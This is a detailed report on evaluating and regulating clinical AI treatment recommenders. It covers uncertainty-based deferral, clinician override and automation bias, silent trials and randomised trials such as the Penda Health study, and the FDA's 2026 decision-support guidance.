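*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows the trade-off on images of the gut. When the test images differed in resolution from the training images, accuracy was 68% if the model answered every case and 85% if it answered only the quarter it was surest about. Most of the gain came from normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it answered. The other three-quarters of the images, which contained most of the remaining abnormalities, went to an expert.

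Selective prediction can worsen a model's performance on the cases it keeps. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. They measured how often a model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. A model combining records and chest X-rays averaged 0.739 on all patients but 0.705 across the thresholds at which it declined uncertain cases. Part of the fall occurs because the measure becomes unstable when few patients with the condition remain. The main cause seems to be that the models were confident that many patients with rarer conditions didn't have them, so the abstention rule kept those errors. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the improvement varied between conditions and was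 rarely significant.

Those tasks have an answer key. For a treatment recommender, developers can measure selective risk for broken safety rules but not for harm. They also need an uncertainty score that makes sense for treatments. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, train five copies of a model and calculate

u = tanh(max σₐ / |μₐ|)

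where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the five values for treatment a, and the maximum is over all treatments. The software consults an expert if u is above 0.2. The difficulty is that this score depends on where the value scale has its zero. A treatment valued at 0.02, give or take 0.01, has a score of 0.46 and triggers a consultation. If the developer adds one point to every value, the choice of treatment stays the same, but the score drops to about 0.01 and nobody is consulted.

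Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients. The software usually holds uncertain cases until it has enough to pick a varied batch for the expert. This collects training data efficiently, but a patient in shock can't wait for the batch to fill.

Even a good uncertainty score improves safety only if clinicians do better on the cases the software declines. The total error rate is

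coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × clinicians' error rate on the declined cases

Suppose the software would make 19 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 decisions, but it declines 200 of those decisions, including 12 of the unsafe ones. The selective risk falls by more than half, from 19 in 1,000 to 7 in 800. But if clinicians working alone choose unsafely in 5% of those 200 difficult cases, they make 10 unsafe choices, and the total only falls from 19 to 17 before anyone reviews the software's advice. Reporting only the selective risk would make the improvement look much larger.

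### Deferring chosen cases

A developer can also decide in advance which patients the software should leave to the clinician. Some choices are obvious, such as patients with bleeding around the brain, but others require evidence about where the model does badly. Sivaraman and colleagues found that their model's advantage over doctors on past records was about the same in patients with severe organ failure as in everyone else. The advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal readings in at least five of eight groups of tests, such as liver and kidney function, so a rule that deferred patients with severe organ failure would have selected the wrong patients.

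Deferral makes most sense where doctors do better than the model. In the complex cases, unaided physicians made better choices than the single recommendation, so the software should not decide alone. Physicians who saw that recommendation did better still, though the improvement over no advice fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). If the improvement is real, hiding the advice in these cases would make care worse, and it would be better to show it with a warning that the model is unreliable for such patients.

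### Dose limits, second readers and defaults

The best argument for a hard dose limit is that it works even when nobody is paying attention. However, it mostly stops errors that clinicians would catch anyway. In the example where a quarter of errors are obvious and the rest subtle, a limit that blocked every obvious error would remove about 5 of the 19 unsafe recommendations but reduce the number reaching patients only from 9.5 to 8.6. If inattention had halved the catch rates, the limit would keep about 3 from reaching patients. Clinicians' measured catch rate would fall once the limit was in place, because only the subtle errors would be left for them to catch.

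Mammography and baggage screening often use two readers. If two doctors each caught 83% of unsafe advice independently, together they would catch 97%, and about one decision in 2,000 would result in an unsafe dose reaching a patient. But doctors trained in the same tradition aren't independent. For untreated low blood pressure, a second doctor would raise the catch rate from 38% to 62% if the two missed errors independently, but only to 45% if they tended to miss the same errors.

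Hospitals can rarely spare a second doctor for every dose, so they may use one only when the first has doubts. The second doctor would then never see unsafe advice that raised no doubts, which in the simulation was 6 of 76 recommendations. If the second doctor also checked a random sample of accepted advice, without knowing the first doctor's decision, the hospital could at least estimate how common such misses are.

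Default settings determine what happens when nobody acts. Suppose emergencies prevent doctors from reviewing 50 recommendations in 1,000. If the infusion pump carries out those 50 anyway, about one will deliver an unsafe dose. If the pump keeps the current dose, no new unsafe dose starts, but a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed stays untreated. The safer default is probably to keep the current dose and page a doctor when the blood pressure crosses a limit.

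If an order form already has the recommended dose filled in, accepting it takes one click and overriding it takes several, so a hospital that wants clinicians to make real decisions should make both equally easy. The wording of a recommendation can also affect the decision. According to *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulation for testing AI advice to psychologists, override rates depend directly on whether the advice sounds assertive or cautious.

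### What an override needs in practice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires signs of trouble that people can see in time, and intervention requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop the system. Naming a doctor as responsible for every decision does not by itself meet any of these requirements.

**Time.** A ward with 20 sepsis patients, each getting a new recommendation every four hours, has 120 recommendations to review a day. The Imperial College researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, and at that pace review would take 14 hours a day. Sivaraman and colleagues' physicians took a median of 106 seconds to decide on a written case, which would add up to three and a half hours. Doctors who already know their patients will be faster, but a hospital that hasn't set aside any time for review can't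 count on an 83% catch rate. Review can work well when clinicians have enough time. *For the record* reports that clinicians' review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations of drafting software, editing took an average of four and a half minutes per note.

Unnecessary warnings also take up doctors' time, and they can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings after too many have turned out to be false. A familiar example is prescribing software, which warns about so many harmless drug combinations that doctors learn to click past the warnings. A recommender that flags its own doubtful advice can easily cause the same problem. The figures below are invented to show why a more sensitive warning can protect fewer patients.

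| Per 1,000 recommendations, 19 of them unsafe | Sensitive warning | Selective warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice flagged | 15 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Safe advice flagged | 98 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of correct warnings that doctors act on | 30% | 80% |
| Unsafe advice stopped because of a warning | 5 | 9 |

The hospital's records would show a doctor answering all 113 of the sensitive system's warnings, and a manager could easily take this for thorough review.

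**Authority.** The nurse who adjusts the infusion is often the first to see that a dose is wrong. If the nurse has to find a doctor before overriding it, the change may come too late. Junior doctors in the simulation asked for a second opinion about 70% of the time, and Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only when senior advice is available. A ward with one junior doctor overnight and a consultant asleep at home may not meet that condition.

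Doctors reviewing a recommendation need information the model didn't use. If they see only the readings it used, they can check its calculations but can't discover what it is missing. An explanation generated by the same model doesn't help much, and neither does a second opinion from a language model that has already read the first opinion. The doctors need to be able to examine the patient, repeat a doubtful blood-pressure reading or look at the heart with ultrasound. Someone approving doses from an office may have full legal responsibility for them without having any of this information.

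When a clinician rejects a recommendation, the system must leave the patient on a treatment that is safe for the next few minutes. Norepinephrine, for example, wears off so quickly that a stop button halting the infusion would be dangerous. The pump should instead return to the last dose a clinician approved, and the nurse should be free to adjust that dose to reach the target blood pressure. Staff also need enough practice dosing without the software that they can take over when it fails.

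**Overriding should carry no penalty.** If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless rejection, a doctor should reject advice once the odds that it is unsafe pass 1 to 10. If a long form or a worse score on a compliance report makes each rejection twice as bad for the doctor, the threshold rises to 1 to 5 and more unsafe advice gets through. Blame can also discourage rejection. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the software while leaving them legally accountable for decisions they had little practical control over. A doctor in that position may find following the software easier to defend than rejecting its advice. Hospitals can reduce the penalty by letting doctors reject advice with one tap, asking for the reason after the patient is stable, and keeping acceptance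 rates out of performance reviews.

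## Silent trials, bedside pilots and randomised trials

Estimates of how many unsafe doses will reach patients rest on old records, simulated wards and some guesswork. To measure the number directly, developers have to run the recommender on current patients. They usually do this in stages, so that few patients are at risk before more is known about the recommender's safety.

| Stage | Who sees the advice | What it can show | What it leaves open | Reasons to stop |
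|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers only | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, and how often the advice breaks safety rules on current patients | What clinicians would do with the advice, and whether it helps | Missing inputs, late advice, or an unsafe rate above the stated limit |
| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians | Whether clinicians use the tool, what they override, and how long it takes | Whether patients do better | A clinician accepts an unsafe dose, or too few patients get any advice |
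| Randomised trial | Clinicians in one group | The average effect on patients of giving clinicians the tool | Rare harms, and which patients were harmed | More deaths or serious injuries than a limit set in advance |

Before each stage begins, the team should write down what would make it stop the study. Once a study is running, it is too easy to dismiss a bad week as early problems that will pass.

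### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the recommender runs on live patient data but the treating team can't see its output. Kildal (2026), in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, calls this a key first step before using a model in patient care. The researchers log each recommendation with the time it appeared and the data it was based on, then check it against the safety rules.

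Some faults appear only when a model runs on live patient data. In a research dataset, for example, a lactate result may carry the time a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it 40 minutes later. A model tested on those records receives the result 40 minutes earlier than it would on the ward, where it would have to make its recommendation without that result or use the previous one.

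A silent trial can't show whether the advice would have helped, because the patients get whatever treatment their doctors choose. Researchers who want to estimate the benefit must still rely on off-policy evaluation, with all its weaknesses. The trial also doesn't test the software on the conditions patients would be in if doctors had followed its advice, because every recommendation is based on a patient's condition after the doctors' own treatment choices.

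Researchers also need a rule for what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. Telling the ward ends the silent trial for that patient, but saying nothing may be indefensible if the warning is plainly right.

### The AI Clinician's two studies

Imperial College London registered two studies, XP1 and XP2, of the AI Clinician on current patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 for a study in two NHS trusts. The researchers planned to run the software in "shadow mode" (a silent trial), then show its recommendations to clinicians to see whether they found them acceptable. The second step seems to have become XP2.

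| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Connect the software to live records and check its safety on current UK patients | Test whether it can run in real time at the bedside, ahead of a large randomised trial |
| Setting | Two NHS trusts | Four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts |
| Planned size | 15 patients | 64 participants |
| Who judges the advice | Off-duty intensive-care doctors | Intensive-care doctors at the bedside |
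| Listed status | Enrolling | Unknown; planned to finish in June 2023 |

XP1 has 15 patients, according to *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of its registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. At about 14 four-hour steps each, they would generate some 210 recommendations, of which about four would be unsafe if the retrained model did as badly as on past records. That many recommendations would be enough to expose a broken data feed or a confusion of units, but hardly enough to estimate an error rate. Even if none of the 15 patients received unsafe advice, the true share of patients who would receive it could be as high as 18%.

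MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the second registration, describes XP1 as showing off-duty doctors batches of de-identified patient data. This format lets experienced doctors judge the advice without risk to anyone, but it doesn't test whether a recommendation would have arrived in time to be useful.

In XP2, the software was to run on dedicated computers at the bedside. For each recommendation, the doctor would record whether the dose looked appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their own prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. The last question closely matches the one in the Imperial College simulation. XP2 could therefore have given some idea of whether physicians object as readily on a real ward as they did in a simulation with a mannequin, although without planted errors it would have included few unsafe doses.

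Both studies limited risk mainly by restricting who took part. Only senior registrars, fellows and consultants could evaluate the advice. The studies excluded patients who were not to receive full active treatment, those unlikely to survive a day, and those admitted after planned surgery. XP2 also kept its log of technical faults separate from the AI Clinician, so that a server failure couldn't disable both.

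XP2's registration lists many technical outcomes, such as delays, freezes and the share of data fields available. It doesn't list deaths or adverse events, and it gives no stopping rule, though a full protocol may contain both. If all 64 participants were patients with 14 recommendations each, the retrained model would make about 17 unsafe recommendations at its past error rate, and doctors would miss about three of them at the simulation's catch rate. Stopping the study at the first unsafe recommendation would probably end it within days, so pausing the first time a doctor accepts one would be more workable.

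Searches of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web found no published results from XP1 or XP2. *AI Clinician XP2*, a later copy of the registration, lists the study's status as unknown, the registry's label for a study that has passed its planned end date without a recent update. The entry was last updated in February 2023. The studies may have finished, stalled or never properly begun. Eight years after the AI Clinician's publication, there seems to be no public evidence of how its advice works at the bedside.

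### What a pilot can find

Pilots often fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026) tested CURATE.AI, which fits a curve to each patient's own responses to different doses. The software needs at least three different pairs of dose and response before it can advise. They planned to recruit 40 outpatients in Singapore but recruited 18. Only three reached the stage where the software gives advice, mostly because the others' doses changed too little for it to fit a curve.

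One of the three was a 30-year-old man taking amlodipine for high blood pressure. The software recommended 7.5 mg when it used a mix of home and clinic readings, and 10 mg when it used a pressure calculated from single clinic readings. His doctor prescribed 7.5 mg throughout. A hospital would want to decide which readings to use before a trial, and a pilot is an inexpensive way to discover that the choice can change the recommended dose.

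In an early version of AI Consult, used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from mid-2024. They judged the advice actively harmful in 115 (7.8%), most often because it suggested an inappropriate drug. The treating clinicians ignored the harmful part in 48 of the 115 cases (42%), adopted it partly in 42 and adopted it fully in 25. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result.

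The clinicians' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 of the consultations, and the tool led them to remove the risk in only 118 of them. So clinicians accepted harmful advice more readily than corrections to their own mistakes. An average acceptance rate would have hidden this difference. The reviewers worked from written notes, which don't always match what a clinician did, but the result was still a good reason to redesign the tool before a trial.

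### Acceptance is part of the treatment

A randomised trial of a recommender doesn't compare the software's doses with doctors' doses. It compares patients whose clinicians have the tool with patients whose clinicians don't. The tool can change a patient's treatment only if its advice differs from the clinician's plan and the clinician accepts it. Roughly, then,

effect of the tool = d × a × b

where d is the share of patients for whom the advice differs from the plan, a is the share of those cases in which the clinician accepts it, and b is the average benefit of the change. If the advice differs for 40% of patients, clinicians accept it half the time, and each change raises survival by five percentage points, survival rises by one point overall. (The formula leaves out indirect effects, such as a doctor who takes a second look at the patient and then does something else.)

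The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if halving the acceptance rate halves the effect, the trial needs four times as many patients. Even when acceptance is low, the main analysis should compare all patients according to their assigned group. Analysing only the cases where clinicians accepted the advice reintroduces confounding, because clinicians choose which advice to accept, probably based on how ill the patient is.

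For the same reason, a trial's result applies only to the way clinicians used the tool in that trial. A hospital that hides the override button, or gives the tool to less experienced staff, changes a and probably b.

### Showing that software is no worse than a specialist

The insulin trial by Ying and colleagues is among the best evidence for a treatment recommender because it tested doses on real patients, and the physicians used all but eight of the system's 760 recommendations. The comparison was demanding, because three endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses in the comparison group. All three also co-wrote the study, though patients didn't know which group they were in.

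It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. This makes sense when the software offers some other advantage, such as saving specialists' time. Ying and colleagues set the margin at six percentage points of time in the target glucose range, or about 86 minutes a day. The number of patients needed in each group is

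n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

where σ is the standard deviation between patients, 1.96 corresponds to the 95% confidence interval and 0.84 to an 80% chance of success if the two treatments are equally good. With an expected σ of 12 points, n is about 63. Allowing for dropouts brings the total to about 140, close to the 142 that Ying and colleagues planned.

Patients in the software group spent 2.7 percentage points more time in range (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The whole interval is above −6, so the software passed. The interval also includes zero, so the trial didn't show that the software was better. The standard deviation turned out to be above 16 points, so the trial would have needed nearly twice as many patients to have the intended chance of success. The software passed partly because patients using it happened to do better in this trial.

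No patient in either group had severely low blood sugar, but zero cases among 75 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.9%. The trial lasted five days on specialist wards in Shanghai. It excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, who are often the hardest to dose.

Overrides can also make a non-inferiority trial misleading. If physicians had rejected every recommendation, both groups would have received physicians' doses and the software would probably have been found non-inferior. A non-inferiority result is therefore informative about the software only when the acceptance rate is high, as it was in this trial.

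In a longer trial by Nimri and colleagues (2020), 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes had their insulin pumps adjusted for six months. Half had them adjusted on the advice of software and half by physicians. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the software was again no worse than the physicians. But when Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 for *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, they found only seven that met their criteria. These were generally small and short, and one had six participants.

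### Blood clots and the choice of outcome

Time in range is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as avoiding blindness or kidney failure. Surrogates change quickly and in nearly everyone, so trials that measure them can be small. A trial that measures a patient outcome such as a blood clot needs thousands of people.

*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence clinical assistant decision support system* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomised 19,785 hospital patients in China to usual clot prevention with or without an alert system. The software read each patient's record, recalculated the standard scores for clotting and bleeding risk every six hours or whenever new information arrived, and sent a text message if the risk was high. Clots occurred in 0.5% of the usual-care group (about 49 patients) and 0.27% of the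 alert group (about 27).

This is a large reduction in potentially fatal clots, but it is hard to see how the alerts achieved it. Moreno, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care*, report that the alerts didn't raise the share of patients who got preventive treatment, or the share who got the appropriate kind. The use of mechanical methods, such as compression devices, rose by 24%, and the intensity of drug treatment rose by nearly 10%. Stronger treatment of the right patients could explain some of the reduction, but with fewer than 80 clots in all, chance may have exaggerated it. Moreno and colleagues don't give bleeding rates, although bleeding is the main harm of stronger drug treatment.

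The trial also provides little evidence about policies like the AI Clinician's. Huang's system took risk scores that doctors already use and applied them promptly to everyone. A learned policy that departs from normal practice carries more risk.

A second large trial is under way and runs until September 2027. Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism* (2025) describes a plan to randomise high-risk patients within the electronic record at a Nashville hospital and three hospitals serving rural communities.

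Some trials measure what clinicians do instead of what happens to patients. According to Clinical Trials Arena, researchers in San Diego tested in 2026 whether rapid feedback from a language model made 66 emergency physicians more likely to follow SEP-1, the US checklist for early sepsis care. HospiMedica International's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* (2026), apparently about the same trial, reports that adherence improved. Adherence is quick to measure, but its value as an outcome depends on the checklist, and some of SEP-1's requirements are disputed.

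### Randomising clinicians in Kenya

Huang and colleagues randomised individual patients, which is the most efficient design, but the same doctor may treat patients in both groups. A doctor who learns from an alert may then treat usual-care patients better, and the trial will underestimate the benefit. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by randomising clinicians, wards or hospitals.

Randomising clinicians rather than patients requires a larger trial, because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The correction for repeated recommendations to one patient applies here too. The required number of patients is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the Penda Health trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers with about 90 patients each and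 allowed for a design effect of 1.5. This corresponds to a ρ of only 0.006, but it means that 9,000 patients provide as much statistical information as 6,000 independent patients.

The trial used a redesigned AI Consult, in which the language model GPT-4o checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, so officers no longer had to ask for advice. The comparison group used the same electronic record with the tool switched off. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation to higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

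Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77). The results probably differ because the randomisation didn't balance the groups within each clinic. One clinic contributed 329 assisted patients and 24 controls, and another contributed 90 and 585. If clinics differ in how often treatment fails, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. Adjustment is the right response, but randomising officers separately within each clinic would have made the result depend less on it. The analysis also excluded 254 consultations in which the wrong officer may have treated the patient. These exclusions outnumbered the failures (196), although they were spread almost evenly between the groups.

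Physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the signal for a critical concern.

| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Officer didn't follow it | 23.2% |
| Reviewers considered the officer's response justified | 28.4% |

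Reviewers thought 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses were unjustified. At most 82 of these were responses to unsafe or neutral advice, so at least 634 were responses to sound advice, which officers probably didn't follow in full. This may be why better treatment plans didn't produce clearly better outcomes, and a trial of the same model could turn out differently if officers accepted more of its advice. The published totals don't show how many of the 42 unsafe alerts officers rejected.

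Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the assisted group died or were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to establish equal safety.

Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of sepsis alerts based on fixed rules that randomised whole wards. Staff on some wards saw the alerts, while the same algorithm ran hidden on the control wards, which were in effect a silent trial. This design lets researchers compare patients whose alerts staff saw with control patients who would have triggered an alert. For a treatment recommender, the hidden output would also show how often unaided doctors choose the recommended dose.

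### Why a large trial can miss a rare harm

XP1's registration includes an estimate that the AI Clinician could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms. A trial to test this would need, in each group,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the tool. In the records used to train the AI Clinician, 22.5% of patients died within 90 days. A 10% reduction would bring that down to 20.25%, so n is about 5,200 and the trial needs about 10,400 patients. That is more than 160 times the size of XP2. If doctors followed only half the advice and the benefit halved, it would need about 42,000.

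Suppose the tool sometimes recommends too much vasopressor, which can cut off the blood supply to the fingers, toes or gut. Suppose also that 1% of patients suffer this injury under normal care and 1.2% do when their doctors have the tool (both figures are invented). With 5,200 patients in each group, the researchers would expect 52 injuries without the tool and 62 with it. Chance alone produces a gap that size so often that the trial would have only about a 16% probability of detecting the harm. To raise that probability to 80%, the trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group.

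The trial would therefore probably report fewer deaths and no significant difference in injuries. A hospital could easily mistake the second finding for evidence of safety, even though the tool would injure an extra 200 people if used on 100,000 patients. The mortality result already includes any patients killed by the advice, so any reduction it shows is net of those deaths. The Kenyan trial faced the same problem with rare events. Simulations after the first results suggested that detecting modest differences would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

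Researchers are more likely to detect serious harms if they name the most likely ones in advance and actively look for them. They can also report an interval for each harm instead of just "no significant difference". In the sepsis example, the interval for extra injuries would run from about 2 fewer to 6 more per 1,000 patients, which shows readers that the trial has not ruled out an increase.

**Stopping early.** A trial this long needs an independent board that can see interim results and stop it. Repeated checks create false alarms: if a board checks five times and stops whenever a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, it will stop about 14% of trials in which the treatment does nothing. Boards therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at early checks, particularly for benefit, since a trial stopped when chance favours the treatment will exaggerate the effect. They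 can reasonably accept weaker evidence of harm, but if the threshold is too low, they will stop many trials of harmless tools. For example, a board that checked after 1,000 sepsis patients and stopped if the tool's group had at least 12 more deaths would end nearly one in five such trials.

The Kenyan trial's board reviewed safety early, after 1,000 patients, and could recommend pausing, changing or ending the trial. Researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours. Three or four such events would be expected among the first 1,000 patients, which is too few to compare totals, so at that point a board has to rely on reading the individual cases. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early because of benefit, on the grounds that the tool only advised clinicians. That omission probably mattered little, but the tool's advisory role isn't a good reason to omit a rule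 for stopping because of harm, since clinicians accept bad advice too.

### What researchers have to report

Two guidelines set out what a published study should contain. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies on live patients, such as XP2. Researchers should describe the intended use, the users and any changes to the software during the study. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) groups DECIDE-AI's safety items into harm to patients, software errors and malfunctions, and how often clinicians agreed with or overrode the advice.

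CONSORT-AI adds items to the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how they handled missing or poor-quality inputs, what expertise users needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the software's errors and say whether others can access it. The version matters because a hospital may be offered a newer one than the one tested. For example, the Kenyan trial tested a model from May 2025, and its results came out 13 months later.

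These are rules for reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy them, and many studies don't satisfy them. Naye and colleagues found 11 studies of AI decision support in primary care up to June 2025, a year before the Kenyan trial's results came out. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it, so readers can't tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from advice that clinicians didn't follow.

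*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) found 54 randomised trials of AI in a search that ran to January 2026. An earlier review it cites used broader criteria and found 86 trials of AI in clinical practice up to 2023. Of the 54, 40 reported a positive result, but most tested chatbots for patients or software that interprets images and signals. Only 15 tested prediction or decision support, a group that includes treatment recommenders, and their results were more mixed. No two of the 54 trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so none of the results has been repeated.

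## What regulators require and who answers for harm

Randomised trials of treatment recommenders are rare partly because the law often doesn't require them. How much evidence a developer must show depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device. The US exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check its advice. The EU has no such exemption. In England, the NHS applies its own safety standards in addition to device law.

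### The four US criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
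3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The law's wording leaves a lot to interpretation, and the main guide to it is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law.

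A "pattern" in the first criterion means repeated measurements, such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single blood glucose result is medical information, and routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally aren't a pattern either.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and validated the software, and the results of the validation studies. It also recommends that the software alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or look wrong. A hospital would want all of this too, but if the developer concludes that the software is exempt, nobody at the FDA reviews the evidence before the software goes on sale.

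### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, so developers had to offer a list of options even where only one made sense. The agency still considers that a single specific recommendation fails the third criterion, but it now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can reverse this policy more easily than if it had declared such software exempt.

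The FDA doesn't explain in its new policy how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. Several antibiotics are often reasonable for the same patient, so the FDA may be applying the test loosely. Read strictly, the policy covers the cases where a doctor least needs a recommender, because the right treatment is already clear.

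There has never been much evidence that giving doctors a list of options protects their judgement. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment on complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw several options chose no better than those who saw a single recommendation.

The guidance also moved urgency and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, where automation bias still counts against exemption. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry rely more on the software because they have no time to consider anything else, so software for an urgent decision can't allow independent review, however well its developer documents it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) both mistakenly describe the discussion of automation bias as removed.

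The FDA counts both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared as automation bias. The second error is easy to overlook with a sepsis treatment recommender. A doctor may leave low blood pressure untreated because the software hasn't suggested a dose.

The guidance gives examples of what is too urgent but sets no threshold. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can escape enforcement, but a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. FDA staff Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for developers, explained that both versions fail the third criterion, but the 24-hour version also fails the fourth, which excludes it from the new policy. Developers whose software predicts risk over a week or a month have to guess whether the policy covers it.

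Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. That citation is weak support, but the concern is sound, because clinicians followed bad advice in several of the experiments described earlier, even with no time pressure. The evidence that urgency makes automation bias worse is weaker. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't make the bias more common, although the resulting errors seemed to be larger.

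### Three recommenders under the criteria

The results below are readings of the FDA's examples, and the agency could decide otherwise in a particular case.

| Criterion | Guideline-based order set | Opaque sepsis dosing model | Language model that suggests therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Probably fails, because it uses repeated monitor readings | Meets it if the model reads only notes and reported results |
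| 2. Medical information only | Meets it | Probably fails for the same reason | Meets it if the information is from accepted sources |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Meets it, because the clinician picks from a list | Fails, because it gives one pair of doses | A list meets it; a single plan fails, though the FDA may tolerate it |
| 4. Independent review | Meets it if the guideline is visible and the decision isn't urgent | Fails | Doubtful |
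| Likely status | Exempt | Device | Depends on design and stated use |

An order set is a standard group of tests and treatments that a doctor can select together. The FDA's examples of exempt software include order sets for admission to critical care that are consistent with clinical guidelines. But the exemption still depends on the fourth criterion, and a doctor treating septic shock may have very little time. An alarm that detects sepsis from the patient's record is a device. A hospital could therefore have a regulated alarm that opens an unregulated order set, and the doctor might experience them as one tool.

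The AI Clinician, a dosing model, would almost certainly count as a medical device. It summarises vital signs over four-hour steps, and the FDA treats even hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings taken from the record as a pattern. It also recommends a single dose of fluid and a single dose of vasopressor, but the policy on single recommendations wouldn't cover it because doctors disagree widely about both doses.

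Redesigning the software would probably not make it exempt. If it showed a range of doses, it might meet the third criterion, but it would still fail the fourth because the patient is in shock. Publishing the whole lookup table wouldn't make the decision less urgent. The FDA does give an example of exempt software that suggests intravenous fluids, but that software uses discrete results from a daily blood panel to suggest several fluids for keeping a patient hydrated, and its user has time to think.

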